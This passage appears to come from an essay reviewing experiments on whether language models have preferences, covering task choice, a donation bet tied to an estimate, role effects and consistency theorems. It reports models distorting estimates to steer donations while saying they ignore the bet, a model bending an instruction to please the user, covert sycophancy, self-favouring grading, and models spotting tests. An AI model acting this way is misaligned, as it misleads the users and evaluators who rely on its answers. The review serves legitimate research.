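In the first experiment, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the outputs were the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so training doesn't obviously explain the result. But they had no models from before this training for comparison.

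To prepare for the second experiment, the researchers let the models write about anything they liked. Of 400 essays, 336 were contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers used a language model to turn some of these essays into questions that might have prompted them, and called the results "leisure" questions. Nearly every model liked these best, followed by questions asking it to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 97 per cent. The models also tended to avoid obscene questions and ones where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

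Professional and scientific work ranked highest in the third experiment, and real estate ranked near the bottom. The models agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.53 for jobs and 0.79 for questions.

Wang and colleagues tested models' coherence by looking for cycles of preference like Maurice's. For questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that had strong position effects. For professional work, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

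A win rate of 97 per cent shows that a model chooses consistently, but not that its preference is strong. The farmer would always take £6 over £5, but would give up very little for the extra pound. The first experiment suggests a way to measure strength. If a model prefers explaining a concept to giving relationship advice, an investigator could attach a list of numbers to convert to the concept question, and lengthen the list until the model switches. If it switches at 40 numbers, and at 20 for a different pair of questions, the first preference is twice as strong, provided that later numbers are no more tedious than earlier ones.

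A model's choice of task is also weak evidence of what it prefers beyond the task. A model that likes explaining concepts may not care whether the person who asked understands the explanation. A model may avoid questions with unwelcome answers, which Wang and colleagues call "covert sycophancy", because it minds the person's disappointment or because the questions are awkward to write about. To find out which, an investigator could have another model answer the question honestly unless the first model does some tedious work to prevent it. The first model would have a reason to do the work only if it minded the disappointment itself.

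### Changing something outside the conversation

Few experiments let a model give something up to change an outcome of this kind. The closest is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). A user asks for the most accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all the giraffes in the world, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a certain threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version of the prompt swaps the two causes. The correct answer is the same in both versions, so a difference between the estimates suggests that the donation influenced the model.

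This has the main parts of an offer of influence. The model can decide where the donation goes, but doing so makes its estimate less accurate than it could have been. Most of the models gave up accuracy to some degree. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. As it did so, there were repeated statements in the summary of its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet.

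A model whose estimates didn't change might have no preference about the donation, or it might care more about accuracy. Betley and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI's GPT models, which showed less bias than Anthropic's Claude models. An investigator could learn more by moving the threshold further from the model's usual estimate, so that crossing it means giving up more accuracy, until the model no longer crosses it.

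In another of their experiments, models first said how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they then had to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tie broken. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they could have used a computer clock to choose randomly. For these models, answers that had no consequences predicted choices that were supposed to be random, even though economic theory may not cover such answers.

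Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Effort seems a better measure of preference than inaccuracy, because an investigator can count the attempts a model makes before giving up. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by offering them things they preferred, and found no reliable effect. The models may not have wanted the rewards, may not have believed they would get them, or may already have been doing their best.

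In some experiments, the rewards and penalties exist only inside a game. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models acted as agents reading letters, and some choices earned more coins than others. The models sometimes passed up an option that would have made them more productive, often after reading criticism or deep reflections. The researchers acknowledge that in some cases the models may have been choosing between more coins and fewer, without weighing the coins against the letters. Wang and colleagues describe a similar game by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, in which a model that earned the maximum number of points was penalized, for example by being shut down.

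Developers have published little more. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover revealed preferences, but only for Claude models and on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These dimensions describe tasks, not what a model would give up to change something else.

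### Does the model believe the offer?

A model may treat the giraffe bet as part of a story. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, and may then have little reason to think any money will change hands. Wang and colleagues argue that in their own design, a model has to work on the task it picks whether or not it suspects a test. They add that none of the options is obviously the one a tester would want.

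This seems right for the next task, because the model produces the consequence itself and doesn't have to trust anyone. It doesn't help with donations. Even Wang and colleagues cut off the professional work after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs) without telling the models. That can't have affected choices the models had already made, but future models may read about such shortcuts in their training data and have more reason for doubt.

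An investigator can test whether a model believes its choices have an effect by varying how much influence it is offered. Suppose a model will convert 40 numbers to raise a charity's chance of receiving £100 by 0.2. If it responds to the influence it thinks it has, it should convert about 80 to raise the chance by 0.4, and none if the prompt says that the charity will get the money anyway. If it converts 40 in every case, the mention of a charity is probably enough to make it do the work. In longer sessions, the investigator could also show the model the results of its earlier choices, so that it learns from experience that they have an effect.

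### Whose preference is it?

A model that passed this test might still be playing the part of a generous assistant, or doing what it thinks the user wants. In one run of the giraffe experiment, a Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the donation to go to the good cause, and looked for a defensible estimate that would send it there. The prompt had asked for accuracy, so the model was going against an instruction, but perhaps for the user's sake. The investigator could check this by having the user say he doesn't care who wins the bet.

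Changing the instructions can distinguish some of these cases. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from the same model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled with an older Claude model's name than to those labelled with GPT-4o's. It stopped favouring any of the names when the prompt told it to be fair, so its bias looks more like a default than a goal, at least in that setting. The same instruction did not remove the bias from OpenAI's Codex.

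On the behavioural view of preference, a model that makes the same choices across many conversations has the preference, whatever role produced it, so the objection that it is only playing a role carries little weight. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role. A mentalist will want to know whether any of the preference remains when the role changes. Reusens and colleagues' comparison of a business traveller role with a student role suggests that very little of a model's preference among hotel rooms remains.

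I think the objection is strongest when someone wants to predict what a model will do in a new role, and weakest when the role is the one people will actually use it in. Training can also make a preference part of the model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one of them close to zero, and its later choices closely matched both targets without instructions about risk in the prompt.

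### When the wording changes the answer

Wording and layout can change a model's choices even when its role stays the same. The hotel club's description was longer than the other features' descriptions. When Reusens and colleagues shortened it, Llama's willingness to pay for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Several smaller models always picked the first room or appeared to prefer higher prices, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

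Researchers can correct for some of these effects. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair of portfolios in both orders. Suppose a model scores the letter A 3 points above B in the first order and 1 point above B after the portfolios are swapped. Half the difference, 1, is its preference for the portfolio first labeled A, and half the sum, 2, is its bias toward the letter or position. The same calculation separated the farmer's wish for rain from her liking for levers. It works only if position has the same effect in both orders.

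The remaining problems are harder to remove. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the twelve models on four of Buchanan and Foster's tests, where 1 is perfect.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
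| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

A single comparison would score 0.122 on the last test if adding the worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. This matters a lot for offers of influence, because the amount a model would give up for influence measures how strong its preference is. Rewording the question may leave the model's preferred outcome the same but change the amount it would give up several-fold. But these models chose without reasoning first, and Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models broke the axioms of expected utility less often when they reasoned for longer.

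### What a consistency test can certify

Andrews proposes testing models with theorems that give the exact conditions under which a set of choices fits some objective. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wet June and 0.6 to a dry June. Someone can sell it a bet on each, at 60p for a £1 prize. The model pays £1.20 and wins back £1 whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a sure loss like this exactly when it cannot be part of any coherent set of probabilities. Afriat's theorem gives a similar test for purchases, which fit some utility function exactly when they contain no cycle of a certain kind.

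The tests don't require questions with correct answers, and investigators can generate as many questions as they like. They can also word the same choice in several ways and count any inconsistency as a failure. If a model passes, no other test of the same data can show that it breaks the standard, which is a stronger guarantee than a list of separate checks could give.

But passing a consistency test doesn't show what the model wants, or that its goals are good. Many utility functions may fit the same purchases, and the data may be too easy to fit. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency in a 2023 study, but it was choosing between only two goods in a limited number of situations. In an even simpler case from the hotel experiment, Gemini was perfectly consistent because it always took the cheaper room for the student, but it did only what the prompt implied.

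For agents that choose under uncertainty, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that tests beliefs and desires together. An investigator would have the model divide a budget between securities that each pay out in one state, at various prices, and check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its purchases. Andrews found no study that had run this test on a language model. A model that passed might still value money differently in different states, as the farmer might in a drought, if its probabilities also differed in a way that led to the same purchases. To rule that out, the investigator would have to let the model influence the states.
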